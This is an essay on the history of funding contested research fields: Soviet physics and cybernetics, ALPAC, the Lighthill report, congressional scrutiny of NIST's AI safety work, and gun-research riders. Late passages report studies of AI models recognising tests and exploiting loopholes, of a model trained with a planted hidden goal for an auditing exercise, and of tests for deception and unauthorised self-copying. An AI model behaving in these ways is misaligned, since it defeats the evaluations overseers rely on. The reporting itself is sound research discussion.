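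Kojevnikov himself explains the postponement as a bureaucratic manoeuvre. In early April the minister of higher education proposed 10 May as a new date. Dmitry Shepilov, head of the party's propaganda department, then advised the Secretariat to postpone the conference without naming a new date, because the organisers had prepared it badly. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion, and the postponement became permanent. Kojevnikov thinks Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who was president of the Academy, probably played a part because he seems to have been in the room on other business, but this evidence is also circumstantial.

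David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, accepts the traditional Kurchatov story. Two Russian historians disagree with both versions. One has suggested that officials cancelled the conference for security reasons, and the other that the Academy's physicists had already won the argument in committee.

The committee's records also show that the threatened purge differed from the one in genetics. The draft resolution condemned individual physicists, several of them Jewish, for deferring to the West or spreading idealism, but nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. The resolution also called for more money for the universities. On Kojevnikov's reading, the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without changing its theories. The critics spared everyone who worked on the bomb, so defence work seems to have protected the people who did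 it, whether or not it stopped the conference. This fits a modest version of Vizgin's argument.

The Soviet Union's need for a bomb did not protect physicists in general from attacks in the press. Soon after Lysenko's victory, *Time* reported that the country had left its physicists alone because of that need, but that the *Literary Gazette* had now turned on them too. Nikolai Krementsov thinks that military value explains why physics and genetics fared differently. If the superpowers had competed over biological weapons, he writes, geneticists would probably have survived 1948 and the Academy's physicists might have suffered instead. Nobody can test that, though the treatment of computing gives it some support.

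### How cybernetics came back

In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, found a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of the design bureau that was building the ministry's computer. He had access because he was studying military uses of computers. He decided the book was serious science and told his former teacher Aleksei Lyapunov, a mathematician at the military artillery academy. Lyapunov encouraged him to write an article and suggested Sergei Sobolev as a third author. Kitov drafted the article inside the library.

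Sobolev had become the youngest full member of the Academy in 1939. He was now deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, in charge of the mathematics for nuclear weapons. Kitov and Lyapunov visited him at his country house, where he discussed the draft and agreed to sign it. According to Peters, nobody knows how much of the text Sobolev contributed.

The two men took the article to *Voprosy filosofii*, the philosophy journal that would soon publish "Materialist". The editors agreed to print it if the party gave permission. Officials in the party's science division accepted that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but said it could not change overnight. They asked for public lectures first, so Lyapunov and Kitov spent 1953 and 1954 giving them. Peters dates the visit to the journal to 1952, when Stalin was still alive. If he is right, the campaign to rescue cybernetics began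 before the worst attacks appeared in print.

Meanwhile, Kitov's standing was rising. In 1953 Aksel' Berg, the deputy defence minister responsible for radar, asked him for a report on Western computing, and the ministry then set up three military computing centres.

In 1955, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov finally published "The Main Features of Cybernetics". They revived the comparison between mind and machine that computer specialists had disowned for five years, though they asked readers to take it "from a functional point of view". Their main example was the computer, whereas Wiener had preferred simpler feedback devices, and this connected cybernetics to a technology the state already wanted. They also added ideology of their own, presenting Wiener as a critic of capitalism and Pavlov as a forerunner of cybernetics, and ending with a call to unmask the enemies of the working class.

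The next article in the same issue was Kolman's defence of cybernetics. He was an alarming ally because he had spent years denouncing mathematicians for ideological errors and had defended Lysenko. Some of his victims called him the "dark angel". He listed Odhner, a St Petersburg engineer, among the Russian forerunners of cybernetics without mentioning that Odhner came from Stockholm.

Critics now found it harder to call cybernetics a tool of American imperialism, because one of its defenders had helped to build the Soviet bomb. If they called it bad Marxism, they had to argue with Kolman, a Marxist philosopher.

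But Sobolev's standing was no lower in 1953, and the article still took two more years to appear. Publication also depended on the political thaw after Stalin's death and on a leadership that wanted a technical remedy for a weak economy. At the 1956 party congress, Khrushchev called for automating whole factories.

### The American cybernetics scare

By 1961 Soviet enthusiasts were promising that cybernetics would run the economy through a national network of computer centres. The party included cybernetics in its new programme, and the press called computers "machines of communism". Officials in Washington took these claims for policy, and the CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) reconstructs this story largely from papers in the Kennedy Library.

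John J. Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, briefed senior officials, including Attorney General Robert Kennedy, at Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's house on 15 October 1962. Ford had their full attention until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He warned that the communist countries had a joint cybernetics programme designed to win the Cold War, and that the United States had none.

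On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have self-teaching computers controlling whole industries, and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to find out how the two countries compared.

Wiesner was an electrical engineer who regarded Wiener as his mentor, and he could recruit people who understood the subject. His panel included the economist Kenneth Arrow, the mathematician John Tukey and several computer scientists. Arrow thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American companies already did. He added that the Soviets were collecting a vast amount of economic data that nobody had worked out how to use. The panel met several times in 1963 and stopped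 after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union the next year, and the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

In 1964 the CIA's analysts reported that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already chosen. In 1966 they identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a national network. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which was responsible for developing the system, was then working in a few crowded rooms and had no computer. It received its first in 1967, a slow machine with little memory, and installed it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968.

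The analysts were probably counting what they could see from abroad. In a report on 1965, the CIA listed at least six major Soviet conferences on cybernetics and related subjects and concluded that progress was accelerating. Soviet journals announced conferences but did not report when an institute had no computer. The analysts who surveyed Soviet research on artificial intelligence for the CIA were more careful. They called the field "far out" and said that nobody could yet evaluate its potential, though they thought that, if it worked, it would be especially useful to a centrally run state.

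Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who worked with Wiesner's panel, wrote in his memoirs that American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years if the panel had called the Soviet project dangerous. Instead, the panel called the CIA's document a fairy story. Simon's account reflects well on him and was written nearly thirty years later, but Arrow's letter from 1962 has the same sceptical tone.

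American AI researchers got generous funding anyway. From 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Marvin Minsky recalled having more money than his group could spend. How much the scare contributed to this is unclear. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, had been part of Wiener's circle after the war, and in 1960, before Ford briefed anyone, he had set out his ideas about people working with computers. The scare may have hurt cybernetics itself. According to Baltic Worlds, it associated the field with communism, which made federal money harder to get, and the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster remembered officials neglecting the subject. The research did better under other names, as it had in the Soviet Union ten years earlier.

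### The Fifth Generation and the answers to it

In the 1980s the feared rival was Japan, an American ally. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. This was a ten-year plan to develop computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and would eventually deal with people in ordinary language. In a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take over the computer industry and urged the United States to respond.

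ARPA, by then called DARPA, started the Strategic Computing programme the same year and spent about a billion dollars on it over a decade. To win over the armed forces, it promised the army a driverless vehicle, air force pilots an electronic assistant and the navy a battle-planning system. Britain's answer was the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. British AI researchers had lost much of their support after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, but the Alvey programme funded their work under the heading "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

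The Japanese government spent over 400 million dollars and got working parallel computers, but the machines needed specialised software and few customers wanted them. By 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that the ministry offered to give the project's software away. The American programme produced useful work on parallel computing and some planning software, but not the general machine intelligence in its plan. DARPA had already cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s. Alvey met one of its aims by bringing universities and companies into joint projects, but it did little to make the British computer industry more competitive. The government replaced it with a smaller programme.

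Japan's project was more substantial than the Soviet computer network, with a budget, a laboratory and published plans. But American and British officials still had to respond to its goals years before anyone could know what it would achieve. The rivalry therefore helped to justify starting a programme, but it became a weaker reason to continue one as soon as the Japanese results disappointed. Researchers who had promised to match Japan also had to show results on a timetable set by the race, whether or not the scientific problems could be solved that quickly.

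### The China argument for testing AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled leading American ones. Four months later John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the congressional committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They asked him to expand the US AISI. In its summary of the letter, the committee described R1 as a wake-up call and praised the institute's technical expertise, testing experience and industry partnerships (House China Committee, 2025).

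The two congressmen proposed that the institute assess the most advanced Chinese models for vulnerabilities and for capabilities that mattered for national security. It would also compare them with American models, help companies prevent the theft of their technology, and prepare for possible developments in the competition. None of these tasks is alignment research or concerns the safety of American models for their users. However, the work requires staff who can test models for dangerous capabilities, and they could test American models too.

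The argument was also useful to an institute that the previous administration had founded, because a politician who would never vote for research on human extinction may well vote for research on China. The letter had support from both parties.

In 1962 Ford had to infer Soviet capabilities from articles by enthusiasts, whereas American officials could run R1 on their own computers because DeepSeek had published its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A public institute that compares the models carefully might do what Wiesner's panel did and tell the government when a threat is smaller than it looks. But its staff would face the temptation Simon described, since their budget would depend partly on the threat.

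### What China funds

China also supports AI safety research, but its government publishes no separate total for it, so outsiders can't reliably compare its spending with Britain's or America's. Some of the money comes through general science grants. Alignment researchers at Peking University, for instance, have acknowledged funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research.

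The clearest public evidence comes from the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models, along with a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI that it wrote with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The tests covered several topics that Silva and Oduro found to be rare at AI conferences, including biological risk and deception. They also covered whether a model could copy itself without permission. The researchers judged that no model had crossed their most serious thresholds.

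China presented its counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government-linked research bodies, and in its first months it mainly represented China in international discussions. Its existence is therefore weak evidence of how much new research China is funding. It suggests that rivalry can lead a state to found a safety body in order to take part in international discussions, just as it might build a computer for prestige.

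The Chinese state also funds work on some of the same questions, which complicates the argument, sometimes made by American opponents of safety spending, that precautions are a handicap that only one side accepts. But an advocate of safety research who warned of a Chinese lead in the field, based on one laboratory's reports and an association's launch, would also be exaggerating and would repeat Ford's mistake.

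### Which safety research a rivalry supports

Defence ministries pay for work they can use, and some AI safety research is clearly useful to them. Testing a rival's models is intelligence work, and protecting a model from theft is ordinary security. Militaries also want to know whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

Rivalry can also support research on a country's own systems. Soviet defence scientists calculated missile trajectories separately at two computing centres to catch errors, even though computing time was very short, because a wrong answer would have damaged their own programme. A general who wants to use an AI system has a similar reason to pay for work on making it follow orders, which includes some of what researchers call alignment. The House committee's four tasks are therefore narrower than the military interest in safety, and a different committee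 could have made a defence case for more of the field.

Other parts of AI safety research fit badly with these motives for funding. Research on discrimination or on harm to ordinary users gives no advantage over a rival, just as modelling a biological cell did not help the designers of Soviet missiles. Other research might show that a country's best model is unsafe. That finding could be very valuable, but acting on it may mean delay, which officials who fund research to stay ahead will not welcome.

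Defence funding can also lead to secrecy. Both sides gain if neither has a serious accident, so a government has good reason to publish a method that prevents accidents, even if its rival will read it. An agency focused on competing with the rival may classify the method anyway. Maiorov could not publish a textbook even though his foreign readers already had everything in it. Separate funding for open research would reduce this problem, as long as the defence agencies did not also decide how to spend it. The Academy's commission promised civilian science a fifth of the computing time, then gave most of it to its own members' projects.

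## How expert reviews decide a field's funding

President Kennedy responded to the cybernetics scare by asking his science adviser for an opinion, and the adviser asked a panel. Most officials deciding whether to fund a disputed field also ask a committee, or one eminent outsider, for a report they can use to justify spending the money or withholding it.

Reviewers can ask whether a field has delivered the product it promised, whether its research is sound, or whether the problem it studies matters enough to deserve public money. A field can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Cancer researchers in 1950 had no general cure, but many of them did careful work, and few people doubted that cancer mattered. Officials can go wrong by treating a reviewer's answer to one question as a verdict on the whole field.

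### ALPAC and machine translation

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences into English. Over roughly the next decade the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Experts disagreed strongly about the field's prospects. In October 1963 the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three agencies, to set up a committee.

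The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that two members had once worked on machine translation but had lost faith in it. The others were linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. The committee heard evidence from people still building translation systems, but none of them were members.

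ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two good reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The research might be intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to save money, improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee decided that agencies had mostly funded the work for the second reason, so it judged machine translation as a product.

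The committee first asked whether anyone needed more translation. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee had found no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation, and it was puzzled that several agencies wanted to spend heavily on mechanising a badly paid trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

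The machines' output was also poor. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In a reading test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing the output helped but removed the saving. The Air Force paid 36 dollars per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation. Contract translators charged 33 dollars, and the Joint Publications Research Service charged 16 dollars per thousand English words.

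Unedited machine output was cheap to produce, but each reader took longer to get through it. Hutchins reports the committee's calculation that human translation became cheaper once a document had more than 20 readers, assuming the machine's version took twice as long to read. If readers were only 21 per cent slower, as in the physics test, the same calculation would put the break-even point at about 95 readers. Those readers also understood less, so the right number is probably between 20 and 95. Few Soviet papers can have had 95 American readers in one office.

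The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. It mostly recommended ways to make human translation faster and cheaper, including computer-made glossaries. In a West German military trial, translators without such a glossary took 66 per cent longer on average than those with one.

ALPAC had a much higher opinion of the linguistic research behind machine translation than of machine translation itself. Programs that listed every possible grammatical reading of a sentence had shown linguists that ordinary sentences were far more ambiguous than they had thought. The committee wanted this work to continue "in the name of science". Before publication, Academy reviewers worried that the report would lead officials to cut funding for computational linguistics as well, so they asked Pierce for a statement of what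 the field needed. He proposed 2.5 to 3 million dollars a year for four or five centres, more than the government's average annual spending on machine translation. The Academy printed his statement at the front of the report.

#### What happened to the money

According to King (1984), the ALPAC report "effectively killed" research on machine translation in the United States. But the decline had begun earlier. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the funding agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. Hutchins finds that projects at Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Research continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The agencies that commissioned ALPAC were therefore already losing interest, and the report gave them a respectable reason to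 stop. It also made it harder to start again, since substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years.

Hutchins also disputes the figure of 20 million dollars, which people have repeated ever since. That total included the cost of ALPAC itself, research at Cambridge in England, and a good deal of computer equipment. He puts spending on American machine translation research nearer 12 or 13 million dollars.

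Pierce's statement did not protect the field's reputation. Hutchins says that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was almost shameful. Jonathan Slocum writes in *Later Years* that when Texas hired him to direct its revived project in 1979, he was well trained in computer processing of language but knew virtually nothing about machine translation, an ignorance he came to blame on ALPAC.

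#### The critics' answers

R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that the committee had never discussed the subject with his team and should have studied the places already using machine translation. One was Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited output. An official there said the output cost no less than human translation but arrived much sooner. In a later survey of users at Oak Ridge and at Euratom's laboratory in Italy, 92 per cent of those who replied called the translations good or acceptable (Gerrard 1976). That figure probably overstates the quality, because people who had given up on the service were less likely to reply. Still, ALPAC had compared the output with a good human translation, while a scientist in a hurry might have been comparing it with no translation at all.

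Hutchins finds two other faults. The committee printed recent translations of a difficult article on space biology beside the neat sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and invited readers to notice that the 1954 sentences were better. But the 1954 program could handle only sentences its makers had chosen, and two of the four recent systems were experimental. The committee also considered only the American government's need to read Russian, although European and Japanese institutions had different needs and research continued there.

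Macdonald predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years. Good translation of general text took several decades, so ALPAC's forecast was better than his. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) calls ALPAC's conclusion "not strictly justified" but considers the cut well timed, because the existing projects had done all they could with the computers and linguistics of the day. That seems about right for the large engineering projects. The committee had reviewed a product and found that it was bad and had few customers. It also said that the underlying research was good, which matters more to a research council than to a purchasing office, but people forgot that part of the report.

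### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Sir James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence. The council was the main funder of scientific research in British universities and had to decide on grant requests in AI. The largest AI group was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran ambitious projects that included a robot.

Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) promised only to describe how the subject looked to a lay person after two months reading its literature. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found the expenses claim in Lighthill's papers, for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. Lighthill's report lists some 50 people, including the leading American AI researchers. But John McCarthy, who had named the field and ran an AI laboratory at Stanford,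 complained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the report did not refer to any specific papers.

#### Three categories

Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or machines for practical jobs such as factory work. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. Category B was "building robots", general-purpose research meant to connect the other two. He found useful results in A and C, which he thought belonged with engineering and with biology and psychology, but mostly disappointment in B. Anyone who accepted this scheme had to conclude that the successful parts of AI belonged to other subjects and that the rest had produced little.

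Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step faces a million possible sequences after six steps. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time, so better hardware helps little unless the programmer finds a way to ignore most of the options. Lighthill thought this had defeated attempts at general problem-solving. He conceded that it had also caused disappointment within category A, where programs tried to prove mathematical theorems.

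Lighthill praised one piece of category B work, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that followed English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks. But he added that "one swallow does not make a summer", and argued that further progress would come from category C. This suggests that his categories helped produce his conclusion, because they let him credit category B's successes to the other categories.

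In an earlier report for the council, Michie had drawn a similar picture of the field, a dumbbell with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other and a connecting piece marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly. Michie had meant the middle as a channel for the two ends to exchange ideas, but Lighthill used it to argue that there was little there to fund.

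#### The replies and the televised debate

The council published the report with several commentaries (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had worked at Edinburgh, also accepted much of the report. But he argued that AI was scientifically valuable chiefly because it made people state theories of thinking precisely enough to test, and that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Michie replied that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had not consulted enough AI experts, especially abroad, and he was still making this complaint in the 1980s.

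That year the BBC also televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill argued that it was, against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy objected mainly to Lighthill's three categories. He regarded AI as the study of problem-solving in its own right, independent of its applications and of how the brain works, and the categories left no place for this. If one took them seriously, McCarthy wrote, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

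Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed about the field's object of study. Lighthill's evidence concerned results, and he had good grounds for saying that the robots had not arrived. But their absence did not show that problem-solving was not a real subject of study. McCarthy could defend the subject without explaining why Britain should pay for a large robotics project that year. In December 1973, one of the council's correspondents offered a more practical answer. He suggested that the Mars "crawler" American engineers were planning would be a real use for category B work, since a vehicle on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth at every obstacle.

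#### Agar's account of its purpose

Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill some direction at the outset, although it presented his report as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes this as a strong hint about what the council, then worried about costs, expected him to find.

The council could have influenced the result by choosing Lighthill, even if Flowers had never shared his own expectations with him. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was tightly connected to practical problems. He had reportedly held back a major 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise for 16 months to rewrite it for engine designers. Someone with this view was likely to be impatient with research that had no user.

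It's less clear that Lighthill applied his principle fairly. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, describes Michie as keen on projects with industrial uses and involved in setting up a company to sell his department's software. Fleck also reports that other Edinburgh departments resented the AI group, which had talent and publicity and did little of the teaching. Lighthill's report helped to settle a quarrel about management as well as one about science. Ten years later, he defended it partly by saying that it had helped Edinburgh to reorganise and move Michie "to the sidelines". He said that difficulties there had driven out Gregory and Longuet-Higgins.

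#### The effect on British AI

British AI researchers lost much of their support after 1973, and people in the field have blamed Lighthill ever since. He said that AI at Edinburgh, at least, had flourished as a result. Neither side is neutral. The council was worried about costs before it received his report, so it might have cut its support for AI anyway.

In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, wrote a new review with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. The following year the Alvey programme, Britain's response to Japan's computer project, brought large sums. Needham had changed his view by then, but the Japanese competition was also new, and the timing makes it hard to credit the increased support to a better understanding of the science.

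### Six members of Congress write to NIST

 

On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the US AISI was created, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The signatories were Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman; Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat; and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees. They wrote as legislators who oversee NIST, not as commissioned reviewers, and were responding to something its staff had told them.

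According to a spokeswoman for Lucas, NIST staff said on 2 November that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. There was no sign of a competition or a public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The spokeswoman's account appears in a December press report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

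The letter criticised the field's research as well as the missing competition. In extracts published in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), the six lawmakers wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by subject experts. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and complained that groups hid behind secrecy and gave no evidence for their claims. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, they wanted NIST to avoid funding, among other things, evaluation methods that lacked validity and research that companies kept secret.

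They asked NIST for a briefing, open awards and the same scientific standards that apply to other federally funded research, but they did not ask it to spend less. They also warned that good tests of AI trustworthiness might take years to develop.

#### The RAND connection

The letter named neither of the two groups. Two unnamed sources in the press report, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, said one was RAND, a think tank with a long history of defence work. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

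RAND was in an awkward position because its senior staff had contributed heavily to the executive order that gave NIST its new duties. That year it had also received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and many researchers thought it exaggerated catastrophic risks. Critics could therefore say that RAND had helped write the policy, had taken private money from people with strong views on it, and was now in line for public money without competing for it.

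None of this shows that the biology research was wrong. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned imaginary biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. A group that wanted only to frighten officials would have had little reason to publish this result, though it applies only to the models of 2023.

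#### The replies

A NIST spokesperson said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions, but would not say what staff had told the committee on 2 November. RAND did not respond to the reporter's questions. The letter did not itself change any funding, but it made an award without competition much harder to defend.

Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded a non-profit that tests AI systems, welcomed the letter and thought Congress was beginning to notice political views presented in scientific language. In its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), Data & Society agreed that the field's methods lacked scientific validity and asked NIST to involve civil society and the communities that AI had harmed. Their involvement would help NIST choose what to measure, but it would not resolve the committee's complaint that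 the measurements were unreliable.

Nine months later, a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said that the executive order promoted "woke" safety standards and would discourage innovation and protect established companies. The letter objected to the aims, whereas the House members had asked whether the research was sound and had called NIST's work in the area important. Better research could satisfy the House members but not the writer of the Senate letter, a difference an official would miss by treating both letters as congressional opposition to AI safety research.

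### The charges against the field in 2026

The complaint about peer review is somewhat weaker now. Silva and Oduro found rapid growth in the number of safety papers at AI conferences, where other researchers review submissions. But companies and government institutes still publish many of the most influential results themselves, including tests for biological risk, often on the day a company releases a model. Ethnographers found that the community relied on trust and reputation, which is close to what the House members called self-referential. Researchers still disagree about what counts as safety, but such disputes are common in young fields and do little harm if each paper states its definition.

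The charge of secrecy is better supported, and it applies most clearly to companies. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) reported that only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. It also warned that small details in how someone runs a test can greatly change the result, so it recommended that developers release their code and data. In the 2025 edition of the transparency index behind that figure, the average score fell from 58 to about 40 out of 100, although the criteria had also changed. Researchers who test for biological risk have a decent reason to keep some questions private, because a full set of questions and answers could help an attacker. They could still show the material to a few cleared reviewers, as weapons laboratories do.

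The strongest criticism was that the field's measures were weak. In 2023 the policy specialist in the press report complained that people who worked on existential risk had no benchmarks. They now have many, but what these measure is in question. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks for language models, including safety benchmarks. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Many were also presented as measuring something broad, such as harmlessness, without defining it well enough for anyone to check.

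The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of another difficulty, which was barely apparent when the House members wrote. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result reveals little about how it will behave afterwards. Some results that looked sound in 2023 therefore deserve less confidence now. Safety researchers found much of the evidence for these problems, which counts against the idea that the field can't criticise its own methods.

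*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes one way to check whether a method works. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had less access to the model and its training data. As in ALPAC's reading test, the organisers knew the right answer and could score people against it. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so success in such an exercise is encouraging but doesn't prove that a method works.

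### The International AI Safety Report as a review

The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared assessment of the science, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the resulting International AI Safety Report since. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The International AI Safety Report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the safeguards work. It does not recommend particular policies or research for governments to fund.

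This arrangement avoids some of the problems with Lighthill's review. No single funder picks the reviewer, and a hundred specialists can read far more than one mathematician could in 39 days. They can also state where they disagree. The report describes a range of opinions on whether people might lose control of advanced systems, from implausible to likely, so it doesn't give ministers a single answer.

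But many contributors work in the field under review. ALPAC and Lighthill risked misunderstanding their subjects because active researchers did not write the verdicts. People who have spent years on AI risk, however, may find it hard to conclude that the risk is small. The range of nominating governments reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Bengio's team also depends on what others publish, so it can't correct for tests that companies keep private. Because the systems change so quickly, the team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 between the full editions.

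The report mostly addresses whether the problem matters and how good the evidence is. A finance ministry that wants to know whether its own grants have produced anything still has to commission a separate review. ALPAC would be a good model for how to begin, since the committee wrote down why the agencies were funding the work before it judged the results. In AI safety research, a ministry might be paying for a test that regulators can use next year, or for an understanding of models that may take twenty years, and it would be unfair to expect the understanding as soon as the test.

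## How legislatures and executives restrict research

ALPAC and Lighthill could only give advice. Stopping a field takes power over the law or funding, and American politicians have four main ways to do it.

A ban makes research illegal, regardless of who funds it. A rider is a condition that a legislature attaches to an appropriation, which is its grant of money to a government body for a stated period. Riders often forbid the body to spend the money on a given purpose. They apply only to that money and expire with it, so Congress has to renew them in each spending law. A budget cut removes the money without anyone having to say what was wrong with the research. The executive can also have political appointees approve grants one at a time. Critics then have no published rule to challenge, and rejected applicants may never learn the reason.

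US Senator William Proxmire used a rider against the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981, and Senator Richard Bryan used a budget cut against it in 1993. Neither measure applied to private money, so part of the search survived.

### Gun violence research after 1996

By the 1990s American researchers were finding correlations between access to guns and gun violence, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was paying for some of the work. The National Rifle Association lobbied Congress to end this funding. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, a rider named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas who called himself the association's "point man". It barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the exact amount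 the agency had been spending on gun research, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Omnibus Federal Spending Bill Explicitly OKs Gun Research* (2018).

The rider's wording banned only campaigning, but the CDC avoided gun research for about two decades. The word "promote" was part of the problem, because a finding that guns in the home raise the risk of death supports the case for gun control even if the researcher doesn't argue for it. Officials could also infer from the budget cut how Congress wanted them to read the rider. An official who funded a gun study and misjudged how Congress would react could lose money for the whole injury programme, while one who turned the study down avoided that risk. Soviet librarians had weighed similar risks with Wiener's book. In 2011 Congress extended the wording to other health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to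 the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*.

Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, calculated in 2013 that the CDC's spending on firearm injury research had fallen by 96 per cent since 1996. In a broader comparison, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017, David Stark and Nigam Shah used other leading causes of death to predict how much research a cause should attract, given how many people it kills. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence received about $22 million in federal research money, 1.6 per cent of the predicted amount, and had 4.5 per cent of the predicted publications. These figures don't prove that the 1996 rider caused the whole gap, because gun research was already a small field.

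The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2018), doubts that the chilling effect was so strong, because President Obama ordered $10 million of gun violence research in 2013. But a president can't appropriate money, and Congress did not provide the $10 million.

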